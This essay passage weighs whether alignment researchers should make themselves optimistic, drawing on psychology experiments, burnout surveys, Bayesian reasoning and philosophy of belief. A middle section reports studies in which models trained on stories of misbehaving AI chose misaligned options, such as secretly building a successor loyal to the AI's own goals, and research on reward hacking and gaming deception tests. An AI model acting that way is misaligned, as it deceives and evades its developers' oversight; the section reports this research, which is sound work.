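The argument from motivation begins with the factual claim that believing alignment is achievable keeps people working. The researcher has noticed that she works longer when she is hopeful, but hope may not be the cause. Good results might make her hopeful and also make the work more enjoyable. To find out what optimism does by itself, psychologists have to change people's expectations at random and observe the results.

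### Longer searches, similar scores

Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015), in *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, ran several experiments of this kind. In one, 102 people practised guessing strangers' ages from photographs. The experimenters then told a randomly chosen half to expect to get 70% of the answers right on the real test, and the others to expect 30%. This changed what people expected, but the two groups scored 43% and 39%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Other people, who knew how the experiment worked and could win a prize for accurate predictions, had predicted 61% and 47%.

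Trying harder may not help much with guessing ages, so the experimenters also used maths problems. The table gives the more hopeful group's lead over the less hopeful one, in percentage points.

| Test | Lead in expected score | Lead in actual score | Lead that others predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing ages | 22 | 3 | 14 |
| Maths, online | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| Maths, in person | 14 | 0.4 | 29 |
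| Maths, online again | 16 | −7 | 15 |

In the last test the less hopeful group did better, probably because it happened to contain people who were better at maths.

These results give rough estimates of k, the amount by which the chance of success would rise if confidence went from none to complete. In the age test, the more confident group was 22 points more confident and scored 3 points higher, which would make k about 0.15. The first maths test gives about 0.06, and neither figure is reliably different from zero. When Tenney and colleagues told new participants exactly how confident each group had been in the age test, the participants still predicted that the more confident group would lead by 14 points, which implies a k of about 0.6. The researcher would need a k of 0.5 for a credence of 0.6 to be self-consistent. People may therefore find a k that high plausible because they overestimate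 how much optimism helps.

Optimism did make people persist longer in a further experiment, in which 310 people looked for Waldo, a small figure hidden in crowded drawings, and could give up whenever they liked. Some were told that they would probably beat three quarters of the other players, and the rest that they would finish in the bottom quarter. The hopeful group searched for 15.0 minutes on average, about a fifth longer than the other group's 12.4. But the hopeful group found an average of 5.6 of the twelve Waldos and the other group 5.3, again a difference that chance could explain.

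The factual premise therefore has some support, as long as it is only about how long people keep going. The implications for a career are less clear, because these tasks took minutes and someone who gives up on a drawing loses very little. Experiments with drawings can't measure the effect of optimism on a researcher who would otherwise leave the field, where it could add years of work.

The feedback in the Waldo experiment also told people how good they were at the task, not how hard the drawings were. Psychologists call confidence in one's ability self-efficacy, and Tenney and colleagues treat it as related to but distinct from optimism. They describe a 1990 experiment in which Bouffard-Bouchard gave 64 undergraduates feedback about how they compared with other students on a verbal task. Students with more confidence in their ability completed more problems, but did not get more of them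 right. These experiments are therefore more relevant to the researcher's belief that her own work will help than to her belief about the whole field.

Most people seem to recognise that optimism helps more when a person has more control over the outcome. Tenney and colleagues asked 305 people about someone with a 70% chance of success who thought it was 85%. Participants thought this optimism would add 3.4 percentage points to the chance of success if the person had a lot of influence over the outcome, and 0.5 points if the person had little. A single alignment researcher is much closer to having little influence.

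### Expecting success and daydreaming about it

Studies outside the laboratory cover longer periods but can't show causes as clearly. Oettingen and Mayer (2002), in *The Motivating Function of Thinking About the Future*, followed graduates looking for jobs, students with a crush on someone, undergraduates facing an exam and patients having hip replacements. Weeks or months later, those who had thought they were likely to succeed had made more effort and done better, while those who had had the most pleasant fantasies about the future had done worse.

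Sevincer and Oettingen (2014) give a reason to be cautious about treating the result for expectations as support for optimism. People base their expectations on their past performance, which is why those expectations predict their future performance well. A student who has passed every exam so far expects to pass the next one, and probably will, even if the expectation itself contributes nothing. In the same way, hopeful alignment researchers might get more done because their projects were already going well.

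*Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy* reports four experiments in which people who had imagined an ideal future had less energy, on physical and behavioural measures, than people who had imagined something neutral or negative, or had questioned the future they wanted. Sevincer and Oettingen's explanation is that a person who vividly imagines receiving her degree enjoys some of the success in advance and may not make the effort to earn it. If the researcher tried to become more hopeful by picturing a world with safe and generous AI, she might work less.

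A different exercise, mental contrasting, has people imagine the future they want and then the obstacle in themselves most likely to prevent it. It normally increases effort only in people who already expect to succeed. *Mental contrasting and energization transfer to low expectancy tasks* (2023) includes a field experiment on school performance in which the extra energy carried over to another task. Participants who did the exercise worked as hard and performed as well on an academic task where their expectations were low as on one where they were high. This bears on the argument from motivation because it suggests that people can sometimes work hard at something without first believing that it will probably succeed.

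### Morale among people who work on AI risk

There is less evidence about alignment researchers. On the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2026, Spencer Greenberg, founder of the self-improvement site Clearer Thinking, described a survey of people working on threats to human survival, animal welfare and similar causes. Between about 60 and 110 people answered each question. Among respondents, 68% had trouble switching off after work, 59% had some experience of burnout, and 52% said psychological difficulties made them at least moderately less effective. 45% had considered cutting back or leaving because of these difficulties.

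Losing nearly half of these people would be serious, so morale matters. But people can burn out on a project they expect to succeed, and the percentages don't show whether those who thought of leaving were the pessimists. The sample was also small and made up of volunteers from several fields, so it provides little evidence about alignment in particular.

Some of the distress comes from working too much. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, had spoken to therapists with clients in this field. She described a "chronic, low-grade emergency state" in which people check the news compulsively and feel there is too little time to stop working. She also recalled being excited when she first learned about such risks, because the problem was important and she could work on something few people took seriously. People can feel this alarm or excitement without thinking that success is likely.

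However, alarm may not keep people working for long. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety* is a first-hand account of a summer at Constellation, a San Francisco Bay Area workplace shared by many AI safety organisations. One resident arrived planning to change their life to join the field, burned out quickly and went back towards a more conventional career. A senior programme manager suggested that burnout can be common even among people who don't work the longest hours, because people who think their work might prevent extinction always have another reason not to stop.

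Greenberg compared such people to Olympic athletes, who would perform worse if they never rested. The comparison applies to hope as well as alarm. If the researcher's optimism leads her to work 50 hours a week and she leaves after two years, she will do less than she would have by working 35 hours a week for three years.

### From fifteen hours to the chance of success

If optimism does give the researcher her extra hours, and she can keep them up, she works 43% longer. In the Waldo experiment, people who searched 21% longer found about 5% more. If research worked the same way, her extra time would produce about 11% more results. This is a rough guess, since the 5% may be due to chance, but most people would expect the fiftieth hour of a week to be less productive than the tenth.

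Now suppose there are 5,000 alignment researchers, and their combined work raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points. An equal share is 0.004 of a point. If she produces 11% more, she adds about 0.00044 of a point, or roughly four in a million. This is close to the three in a million that followed from a k of 0.00001. Even someone who contributed a hundred times as much as the average researcher would add less than a twentieth of a percentage point by becoming optimistic.

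AI systems now do some of this work. Anthropic's model Claude leads 26% of the company's AI research and development, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists AI's share of research as one of three things the public should be able to follow, along with how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power. The 26% covers AI research in general, so the share for alignment could be higher or lower.

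AI's role in research could weaken or strengthen the link between human optimism and success. This example assumes that AI leads 26% of alignment research too, and that the field's k would otherwise be 0.10. If AI does its share regardless of how researchers feel, only 74% of the work depends on their morale, and k falls to 0.074. But if people have to set tasks for AI agents, each extra human hour could also produce more AI work. If AI's contribution grew in proportion to human hours, k would rise to about 0.135. If the chance of success would be 0.30 without any confidence, the field's self-consistent credence would be 0.324 in the first case and 0.347 in the second, instead of 0.333.

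The link will probably get weaker. AI agents can supply more hours without encouragement, and people's work will increasingly be deciding which problems matter and which results to trust. In the experiments, optimism made people spend longer on a task but didn't make their answers more accurate. AI is also getting better at choosing what to do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal test at difficult points in real research sessions, in which Claude's choice of next step matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026.

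But for now, people still make many of these decisions, and they need accurate estimates to make them well. In another of Tenney's experiments, participants thought that someone who needed motivation to carry out a plan should overestimate its chance of success by about 8 points, but that someone who had to make important decisions based on that chance should estimate it accurately. An alignment researcher has to both stay motivated and make such decisions, often on the same day.

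### What AI systems learn from text about AI

Optimism might also help by changing the text that language models learn from. That text includes many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. If a model learns from them how an AI is supposed to behave, pessimistic writing about alignment could help cause the misalignment it predicts. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment.

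In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea by training small language models from scratch and varying only the training text about AI. In two versions, about 1% of the text was made-up documents in which an AI faced a difficult choice and behaved well in one version and badly in the other. Each model then answered thousands of questions with one aligned and one misaligned option. In one question, an AI designing its successor could make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option.

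| What the model read about AI | Questions on situations in the documents | Questions on other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| The same, plus AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text, plus AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and some of that effect survived the further training that turns a model into an assistant. When the experimenters also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the good examples chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, after this further training, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the one trained on ordinary text.

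Later tests were less encouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training a model similar to the company's o4-mini on 230,000 of the same documents and then on reasoning. On Tice's questions, the version trained on documents about well-behaved AI still did best, but by a smaller margin. In conversations and in tasks where the models acted as agents, it had no consistent advantage over the version trained on documents about misbehaving AI, which sometimes behaved better.

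Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that even a large effect can be fragile. Their models chose crews for trading ships. One model first read many documents about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair principles even when a cheaper crew was available. It then practised on 8,192 examples in which the fair crew was also the cheapest, so the examples didn't show which motive was right. When the two motives later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the experimenters changed just 164 of the practice examples to favour profit, that figure fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as much as before.

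*Shallow Beliefs (2026)* reports a similar gap between a model's stated beliefs and its behaviour. Its experiments concern reward hacking, where a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. This can lead to misbehaviour elsewhere. Training on made-up documents convinced a model that reward hacking was compatible with being aligned. The model defended this view even under hostile questioning, but the belief didn't stop the misbehaviour from spreading.

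These experiments changed the models' training data and didn't depend on what the researchers believed. Someone who puts the chance of success at 30%, or at 3%, can still add documents about well-behaved AI to that data. The documents describe how an AI acted in a particular situation, so they don't have to claim that alignment will be achieved.

A researcher's optimism could still affect what she publishes, and models may learn from that, but her contribution would be tiny. Tice and colleagues generated about 7.5 million documents depicting aligned AI, so a hundred hopeful essays would amount to one for every 75,000 of those. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* makes the same point in defence of writing about AI disasters. It argues that models already learn from thousands of stories about good and bad AI, so one more would have almost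 no effect, and that companies could remove such stories from the training data if they proved harmful.

### How much a hopeful expert should persuade us

The motivational benefit can also count against optimism, because it gives people a motive to be hopeful that has nothing to do with the evidence. Suppose a government official puts the chance that alignment will be achieved at 0.40. She then hears an expert say that it probably will be. How far this should move her depends on how likely the expert was to say so in either case. By Bayes's rule, her new credence should be

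(0.40 × h) / (0.40 × h + 0.60 × m),

where h is the probability that the expert would make a hopeful statement if alignment will in fact be achieved, and m is the probability that he would make one if it won't be.

Suppose an expert follows the evidence, which is informative but imperfect, so that h is 0.9 and m is 0.3. The official's credence should rise to 0.36 / 0.54, or about 0.67. Suppose instead that the expert needs hope to get through the week. He would be more likely to sound hopeful whatever the truth, so let h be 0.95 and m be 0.7. Her credence should rise only to 0.38 / 0.80, or 0.475. If she had reached 0.67 before learning about his motive, she should reverse most of that increase.

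Other experts have the opposite motive. An organisation that raises money to prevent an AI disaster has a reason to make disaster sound likely, and some people work hardest when they are frightened. For such an expert, let h be 0.3 and m be 0.05. The table shows what the official's credence should be after hearing each kind of expert. All the figures are invented.

| The expert's motive | After a hopeful statement | After a gloomy statement |
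|---|---|---|
| None apart from accuracy | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| To stay hopeful | 0.475 | 0.10 |
| To raise the alarm | 0.80 | 0.33 |

An expert's motive weakens the evidence from statements it encourages far more than from those it discourages. If an expert who needs hope sounds gloomy, the official should take him almost as seriously as she would an expert with no such motive. If someone with strong reasons to sound alarmed is hopeful, she should give his opinion more weight than usual. The researcher in *You're allowed to care about things besides AI safety* might be an example, since the people he talked to wanted him to carry on regardless.

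It is often hard to tell which way a person's motives bias their opinion. Samuel Marks and Evan Hubinger work for a company that benefits if customers trust its models, so their warnings might deserve extra weight. But they also lead research on alignment, which seems more important the harder the problem is. The official may have to guess, and she can't assume the two motives cancel out.

Asking more experts helps her less if they share a motive. Suppose three experts who need hope reach their views independently and all make hopeful statements. Together, these statements should raise her credence from 0.40 to about 0.63, which is less than a single expert without the motive could raise it.

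Opinion in the field can become more hopeful even if nobody's judgment is biased. Suppose half of 100 alignment researchers are hopeful, and over five years 80% of the hopeful ones stay but only 40% of the others. That leaves 40 hopeful researchers and 20 others, so a survey would find that two thirds of the field is hopeful, though nobody has changed their mind. People who think the problem will solve itself may leave too, which would push the result the other way. The more hope keeps people working, as the argument from motivation claims it does, the more a survey of those who remain is likely to mislead.

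None of this is a reason to discount the evidence an expert presents. If he points to an experiment, the official can have someone check it, and the expert's need for hope doesn't affect whether the experiment was sound. That need might still affect which experiments he mentions, as one reader of *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* suspected.

The researcher has to treat her own optimism in the same way. If she feels more confident after a good week, and knows that she relies on confidence to keep working, her feeling is weaker evidence about alignment than it would be in someone who had nothing to gain from it. Her optimism may also harm other people. Once officials learn that alignment researchers cultivate hope to keep working, they have reason to discount every reassuring statement from the field, including those of researchers who only followed the evidence.

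## What the benefit supports if it does not support the belief

Shah, Hieronymi and Rinard could all agree that the researcher's fifteen extra hours give her a reason for something. She might try to make herself more optimistic, but she might also work longer without changing her estimate, or find another attitude that keeps her going.

### Answering a question and managing a mind

If you believe that the drive to the airport takes forty-five minutes and then learn that you must leave at rush hour, you think again about how long the drive will take, and your belief changes. Hieronymi calls this evaluative control. You exercise it by answering a question about the drive, and you don't have to do anything further to your belief. But if you change your mind about which shoes to wear, you still have the old pair on until you change them. Hieronymi calls the control we have over objects such as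 shoes and coffee cups managerial control, and she thinks we can also exercise it over our own beliefs.

Acting to gain the benefit of a belief is often innocent. If you can't sleep because you are worried that your friends didn't get home through a storm, you might phone them, since you would sleep if you believed they were safe. Your wish to sleep justifies the call, but only what you learn from it can justify believing that they are home. You can also act to make the belief true. In Richard Feldman's example, someone who has a reason to believe that his office lights are on can switch them on.

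The researcher can manage her beliefs about alignment in both ways. She can read the latest results closely, hoping that they are good. She can also try to make alignment succeed, which is already her job, though this is a slow way to become more optimistic. If neither works, she would need something like the pill that Shah imagined for Bob. Hieronymi doesn't claim that such a pill is impossible, but she points out that people who act on themselves in this way take on a new burden. While the researcher is deciding whether to take the pill, she has to justify only taking it, and can cite her fifteen hours. Once it works, she believes that alignment will be achieved, and anyone may ask her for evidence that it will, which the fifteen hours don't provide.

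### Schmidt on socks and haircuts

Rinard's wool socks example poses a problem for evidentialists, because going to the sock drawer looks much like spending a year among optimists. Schmidt (2021), in *On believing indirectly for practical reasons*, accepts the likeness but denies that it helps pragmatists. He treats wearing socks as a state, like having short hair or being outside. Saying that someone has a reason to have short hair seems to mean only that she has a reason to get it cut. If you tell a friend that he should be outside in such lovely weather, you are telling him to go out, or to stay out if he is already there. It would be absurd to say this to someone locked in for the day, unless you meant only that being outside would be nice for him. Similarly, a practical reason to be optimistic may be only a reason to make oneself optimistic or to stay that way, and evidentialists have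 never denied that such reasons exist.

Rinard argues that an intention always comes between a reason and an action. Schmidt replies that an intention may help cause you to raise your arm, as the firing of your neurons does, but you don't use either as a means of raising it. The researcher, by contrast, would use the year among optimists as a means of becoming confident.

The same analysis explains some ordinary claims about what people ought to believe. People say that a man ought to believe in human-induced climate change, and they may resent him if he doesn't. An evidentialist can say that they blame him for failing to look into it. Likewise, a colleague who tells the researcher that she ought to be more hopeful may mean that she should stop reading bad news late at night.

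Schmidt leaves two replies open to pragmatists who agree that people must be able to respond to their reasons. They can argue that some reasons for being in a state are more than reasons to act, or that people can sometimes believe something directly for a practical reason. He thinks the second reply is more promising, although it requires pragmatists to defend the kind of believing at will that Hieronymi considers impossible.

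### Knowing where a belief came from

The philosopher Jonathan Bennett imagined a community called Credam, whose members can will themselves to believe something useful. They can do this only with claims for which they already saw some evidence, and afterwards they forget having done it. If someone tells a Credamite how he came by such a belief, he either rejects the story or loses the belief. Hieronymi argues that Credamites make themselves believe, as the rest of us sometimes do, but without needing something like a pill, and that this isn't believing at will.

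The forgetting matters because a researcher who remembers taking an optimism pill knows that she would feel equally confident if alignment were hopeless. Hieronymi accepts that a person can be stuck with a belief she finds implausible, but calls this condition incoherent and unstable. By contrast, someone who remembers phoning her friends because she wanted to sleep has no reason to doubt that they are home. Schmidt mentions a distinction of Flowerree's that fits these cases, between managing one's beliefs to find the truth and managing them to have a useful belief whether or not it is true.

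A year among optimists would probably influence a researcher through both the results she read there and the company she kept. Suppose her credence that alignment is achievable rises from 0.3 to 0.7. She could send any results she would otherwise have missed to a colleague who stayed behind and who also started at 0.3. If he moves only to 0.4, she should suspect that most of her own change came from the company, and lower her estimate accordingly. If she badly wanted to keep the belief, she would be tempted not to ask him.

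### False confidence in compartments

Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, once thought he could get the benefits of a false belief while remembering it was false. In *Dark Arts of Rationality* (2014), he says he thought it moderately probable that he could eventually understand any idea a human had ever had. When a technical problem threatened to overwhelm him, he entered a mental "compartment" in which this was certain. In another, his willpower never ran out, although he was writing elsewhere about how it did. He never fully believed these things, but he found that acting as if he did gave him energy he couldn't reach otherwise. He advised readers to keep checking such beliefs against their real ones.

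Soares also went further and made himself feel sure of something he didn't believe on reflection. If a problem deserves 30% of the world's research effort, it is better for 30% of researchers to work on it full time than for everyone to give it 30% of their time. But Soares found it hard to devote himself entirely to something that felt like only one problem among several. So he cultivated a gut feeling that dangerous AI would arrive within fifteen years, an alarming claim rather than a hopeful one. His considered view was that it could take decades and might not come at all. He warned that the technique could cause guilt and intense stress, and didn't recommend it. In a note he later added to the essay, he disowned the whole approach and said that people can get all of its benefits without making their beliefs less accurate.

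The fullest objection came in *a dialogue on doublethink*, whose writer had used a similar trick against lateness. She would look at a deadline, come to believe it was earlier, and forget the real one. She might think a 2:30 flight left at 2:00, then be surprised to find herself early. She grants that this improved her life, but she gave it up because it interfered with a more valuable habit, noticing when something doesn't make sense. Someone who sometimes benefits from ignoring confusion has to pause each time to decide whether to look into it, and by then it has often gone. She is now sometimes late, but after she stopped, she realized that she resented some of her boyfriend's requests and had been denying it for months. She also began following up her confusion several times a day instead of a couple of times a week.

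Soares replied that many people who reason better than he does get less done because they lack motivation, not accuracy. He and the person he was answering were each drawing on their own experience, and the trick may suit some people better than others, but it seems a poor fit for alignment research. When a model's score on a deception test improves, a researcher has to notice if the model could have got that score by working out what the grader wanted. If she has trained herself to ignore discouraging doubts, she is likely to miss this one.

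In the comments on *Dark Arts of Rationality*, a former wrestler questioned whether false confidence was needed. His coach used to say that nobody wins without believing he will win. But the wrestler accepted defeat before his matches, concentrated on winning anyway, and won a few that nobody thought he could. He considered this more stable, because a wrestler who depends on certainty may crumble when a match goes badly. Soares answered that the wrestler's attitude didn't give him the same reserves.

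### Working at 30% and working at 3%

The wrestler's approach makes sense for alignment too, because whether work is worth doing depends on how much difference it makes:

expected benefit = (chance of success with the work − chance without it) × value of success.

Suppose again that a field of 5,000 researchers together raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points, say from 10% to 30%. On a gloomier outlook, both chances are ten times lower, so the researchers raise the chance from 1% to 3%. Success would save eight billion lives. A typical researcher could instead take a better-paid job and give $2 million over her career to charities that save a life for every $5,000. All these figures are invented.

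| | Success is 30% likely | Success is 3% likely |
|---|---|---|
| Chance if nobody worked on alignment | 10% | 1% |
| Chance with 5,000 researchers | 30% | 3% |
| One researcher's equal share of the difference | 0.004 points | 0.0004 points |
| Lives her work would save on average | 320,000 | 32,000 |
| Lives her donations would save instead | 400 | 400 |

On either outlook she does far more good by staying. Staying would still do slightly more good if the chance of success were only 0.04%, with the field responsible for the same fraction of that chance. Crediting her with an equal share of the field's effect probably exaggerates what would be lost if she left, since other people would take over her most important tasks. But at 3%, even a fiftieth of that share would save 640 lives on average. Someone who distrusts any argument that multiplies a tiny probability by an enormous good may still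 hesitate, but can instead consider the larger probabilities for the whole field, whose 5,000 researchers together raise the chance of success from 1% to 3%.

The extra fifteen hours can pass the same test. If they would make her 11% more productive, as in the rough estimate based on the Waldo experiment, they would save about 35,000 lives on average at 30% and 3,500 at 3%. So she has a strong reason to work the longer week even if her credence stays the same. Believing that success was likely might make her act on that reason, but it wouldn't make the reason stronger. The belief could even weaken the reason, because her extra hours would save nobody if alignment were going to succeed whatever she did.

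### Acting as if a doomed plan will work

A good expected value doesn't always motivate people. In April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime alignment researcher, published a post about this that announced a strategy of "Death with Dignity". The post was partly an April Fools' joke, but its argument was largely serious. He thought humanity was almost certain to fail. Ladish's *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky admits that it is hard to keep fighting when doubling the chances of survival "will only take them from 0% to 0%".

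Yudkowsky therefore suggested a different goal, which was to help humanity die with more dignity. He measured dignity by the log odds of survival:

log odds = log₂(p / (1 − p)),

where p is the probability that humanity survives. Every doubling of the odds adds 1, whether it takes p from 0.001% to 0.002%, from 3% to 5.8% or from 30% to 46%. Someone with terrible prospects can then still achieve something that she can count. The measure is a poor guide to how much good she does, since the last of these improvements would save about 16,000 times as many lives on average as the first. But log odds rise whenever the probability does, so anyone comparing plans by their chance of success will rank them the same way on either scale.

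In the same post, Yudkowsky warns against the temptation to keep up morale by assuming that a clever scheme for saving the world will work despite strong arguments that it can't. Someone might reason that if those arguments are right, everyone will die anyway, so he may as well act as if they are wrong. Yudkowsky objects that people who reason this way rarely stop at one convenient assumption, and assume away the next unpleasant fact as well. After five independent assumptions, each with a 20% chance of being true, they are planning for a situation with a probability of about one in 3,000. Meanwhile, the scheme uses up money and people. If unexpected good luck does arrive, the people best placed to use it will be those who have been working on the problem as it really is.

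None of this counts against working on a plan that one thinks has a 3% chance of working. A person working on such a plan can still ask a colleague to look for flaws in it, switch to a better one, and support slower AI development in case every plan fails. Someone who acts as if the plan will work has no reason to take these precautions.

Ladish thought Yudkowsky's strategy was right but found the talk of dying depressing. He proposed a phrase from the card game Magic: The Gathering instead. A player who is losing badly should "play to her outs", which means working out which cards could still win her the game and preparing to draw one of them. Suppose one of the 30 cards left in her deck would win her the game and she will lose if she draws any other. She should play as if the winning card were coming, even though the chance is only about 3%, because nothing she does will matter if it doesn't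 come.

Alignment is rarely like this. If one approach fails, another may succeed, so acting as if the first will work can waste a real chance in the other 97% of cases. Ladish recognises that the world is more complicated than a card game, and says that playing to one's outs might mostly mean searching for them. He also defends choosing one thing that any successful plan would need and working on that, even if the rest of the plan seems unlikely to be achieved. One example might be a reliable test for deception.

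### Acceptance

Anyone designing a test for models that don't exist yet has to assume that there will be time to use it. The philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Michael Bratman call this kind of assumption acceptance. To accept a claim is to use it as a premise in deciding what to do, whether or not one believes it. Bratman adds that a person can accept a claim for one purpose and not for another. The researcher does this when she assumes success in her planning but still answers "30%" when a government asks how likely success is.

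Hieronymi doesn't discuss acceptance under that name, but in *The Wrong Kind of Reason* she counts usefulness as a proper reason for supposing something. If acceptance works the same way, the researcher has the right kind of reason to accept that alignment will be achieved, because accepting it would help them work.

It is less clear that acceptance would get her to work longer. Hieronymi remarks in a footnote that an attitude we could adopt at will couldn't express a conviction that its object is valuable. Acceptance seems to lack conviction too, and conviction may be what makes the researcher work the extra hours. Soares's compartments let him act as if he were certain of something he didn't fully believe, which is some evidence that acceptance can be enough for certain people. The premise might help her draft a research plan, but she shouldn't rely on it when deciding whether a system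 is safe to release.

### Hope

On a common philosophical account, to hope for something is to want it while thinking it possible but not certain. If that is right, the researcher can hope for success whether they put its probability at 30% or 3%.

Whether the motivational benefit is the right kind of reason for hope depends largely on what counts as a reason for wanting something. If your team must win tonight to reach the championship, that is a reason to want to win. If your teammates would be offended to learn that you didn't care, that also counts in favour of wanting to win, but Hieronymi says it is a different sort of reason, because it shows only that the desire would be good to have. The hours of work that hope motivates in a researcher are a reason of this second sort. They make hope useful, but they don't make aligned AI any more possible or any more worth wanting, so they are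 the wrong kind of reason for hoping. The researcher hardly needs them as a reason, since the survival of humanity is an excellent reason of the right kind.

The researcher may hope for success without thinking about it much. She can choose to think about it more, and if this is useful, that is a good reason to do it. Ladish finds that thinking about a glorious future helps him get up each morning, and he sees no conflict between hope and a low chance of success. Doing the same might not help the researcher, since in experiments people who pictured an ideal future had less energy afterwards.

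### Resolve

Someone who resolves to work 50 hours a week forms an intention to do so and means to stick to it on discouraging days. By Hieronymi's test, a reason of the right kind for this intention is one that bears on whether to work 50 hours a week. The good that the extra hours would do bears on that question, so it is a reason of the right kind for resolving to work on alignment, even though it couldn't settle whether alignment will be achieved.

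Even the usefulness of having an intention can usually count as a reason to decide to act. Hieronymi imagines a boss who wants you to intend to finish a job by the end of the day but doesn't care about the job. You can decide to finish it in order to have the intention she wants. If the researcher's resolve would encourage her colleagues, she can likewise decide to work longer partly for that reason. Cases like Kavka's toxin, where the value of an intention gives no reason to carry it out, are unusual.

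Resolving to work longer is also the most direct substitute for the belief, because working longer is what the belief was supposed to make the researcher do. But intentions can fail. On Hieronymi's account, a person who intends to do something will do it if nothing interferes, she doesn't change her mind and she isn't weak-willed. The researcher may have already resolved to work longer several times. If so, she can manage her intentions too, not just her beliefs. The government in Hieronymi's example, which wanted an intention to retaliate as a deterrent, could rig its bombs to explode at home if it doesn't launch them after an attack. Similarly, the researcher could promise a colleague a draft by Friday.

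### Someone who cannot work without the belief

A pragmatist will say that this advice only helps people who can take it. *MIRI's "Death with Dignity" in 60 seconds* observes that people who think nothing they do has a decent chance of working often do nothing at all. Ideally they would change their psychology, but the post adds that this has proved really hard. A man who has tried might understand the expected-value calculation, want alignment to succeed and make resolutions, yet still spend his days in bed. But when he believes that alignment will be achieved, he works 35 hours a week.

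For evidentialists, the man has no reason to believe that alignment is achievable, though he may have an excellent reason to make himself believe it if he can. *Doxastic Dilemmas and Epistemic Blame* (Schmidt 2024) describes a traditional view on which there is only what we ought epistemically to believe and what we ought practically to cause ourselves to believe. On this view, the man may be right to join an office of optimists even if he then holds a belief that he epistemically ought not to hold. This is uncomfortable but not contradictory. A soldier may have a good reason to get drunk before an amputation even though his judgment will be poor afterwards. Hieronymi can say much the same.

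Pluralists can go further and say that he may believe what he ought to believe. Bradley's rule gives a move from 0.3 to 0.6 a penalty of 9 units if the evidence has the same weight as before, and a whole career's work is more likely to outweigh that penalty than fifteen hours a week. Rinard would say that he should hold the belief if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks.

In practice, all of them would have to consider how much harm his overconfidence might do. On the better outlook in the table, an average researcher adds 0.004 of a percentage point to the chance of success, or one part in 25,000. If the man's overconfidence lowered that chance by more than this, for example by leading him to approve a system that a more cautious person would have stopped, it would do more harm than his work did good. That is a serious possibility if he decides which models to release, but much less likely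 if he keeps the computers running. So if he can't work without the belief, he should look for a job in which other people make the estimates.

He should also check that he can't work without optimism. People overestimate how much optimism improves their results, and they may also overestimate how much they need it. Before he tries to change what he believes, he could spend a month on a project that interests him for its own sake, with a colleague who expects him at nine each morning.
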